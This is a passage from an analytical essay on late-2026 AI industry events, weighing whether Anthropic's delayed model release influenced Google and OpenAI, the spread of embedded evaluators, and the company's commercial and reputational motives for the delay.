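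| December 1 | | Altman predicts that AI will advance faster in 2027 |

This sequence doesn't prove that rivals rush in when a careful company steps back. Google released Neon 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, so the release can't have been a response to the announcement. Google's decision to build the model probably wasn't a response to OpenAI's September pause either, because companies plan and train such models over many months. Google would very likely have released something that autumn whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had done.

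Neon was not a major advance over its rivals. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes it as a model between a larger and a smaller Gemini, meant to balance depth with efficiency. Google put it third on an index of general ability compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company described the improvement over Google's larger model as small.

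It is also unclear whether Google is a less careful developer. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, and the company has published a safety framework and says Neon keeps the larger model's protections against severe misuse. Those are Google's own claims, and releasing four models in seven weeks hardly shows restraint. But anyone who argues that restraint gives reckless developers the lead has to show that the company gaining ground is more reckless as well as faster.

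OpenAI's return is more direct evidence against a simple version of the claim, because the company remained among the leaders after its pause, even if it lost customers. It paused in September and was selling a new frontier model in November. OpenAI reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, though he found it less useful in some ways and mostly kept using one of Anthropic's models.

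Anthropic's argument against promising to pause alone assumes that a careful developer that paused would lose its position. The events of 2026 suggest that a developer can pause for a few weeks without losing it, but they don't show that it could pause for a year. Companies could also lose their position gradually through a series of short delays that each seemed tolerable. This record is therefore not evidence that a 14-day wait would be ruinous or that a long pause would be safe.

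### Whether anyone followed

Embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for the "Race to the Top." Amodei committed to them for Anthropic alone in September, and by late November the company was working with some. The White House accord recommended similar arrangements for the whole industry. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

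It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic's example deserves. The Hugging Face attack put OpenAI under pressure to persuade the public that it could be trusted, so it would have had reason to let outsiders in even if Anthropic had done nothing. The accord also gave companies a common request to respond to. An evaluator who watches a company's work need not slow it down, so this example is easier to follow than a delay.

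OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on AI's intelligence. They also decided to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is commercially sensitive. Publishing it would give rivals some of the information required for a conditional commitment. However, press accounts of the statement don't mention a matching delay.

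The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that AI had advanced greatly in 2026 and that he expected the pace to increase in 2027, according to a Malayalam-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). That prediction would be surprising from a company about to copy Anthropic's wait on its own, though Altman could expect a faster race and still want common rules to restrain it.

A few days is far too short to judge Anthropic's influence. Even a rival that wanted to follow would have to change its plans for staff and computing power, and might wait to see whether Anthropic kept its word.

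### Motives and self-reporting

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to announce a delay. It had gone public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of roughly $90 billion at the valuation of around $1.3 trillion given by Scripps News.

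Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Even so, this is some evidence against the view that markets will always punish a company for being careful, and it makes the delay harder to count as a sacrifice. Investors might be much less pleased if the delay grew to a year.

The company's reputation was also at stake. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A company in that position could gain from a visible act of caution. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do without public scrutiny, even if the caution was sincere.

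Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay is hard to check. Nolan describes rumours that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. Mowshowitz notes that in early December American security agencies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography, and that a group of companies including Anthropic urged a rapid move to stronger encryption. This does not show that a dangerous discovery caused the delay, but if one did, Anthropic's case would look more like OpenAI's.

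The length of the delay is also Anthropic's own measurement. Anthropic chose the original November date, and because large technical projects often run late, outsiders can't easily tell whether it would otherwise have started on time. An evaluator with access to the company's earlier plans could settle this.

Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it starts on schedule, that may only mean it has finished the work. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if the safeguards weren't ready and Anthropic kept waiting even though a rival was about to overtake it.
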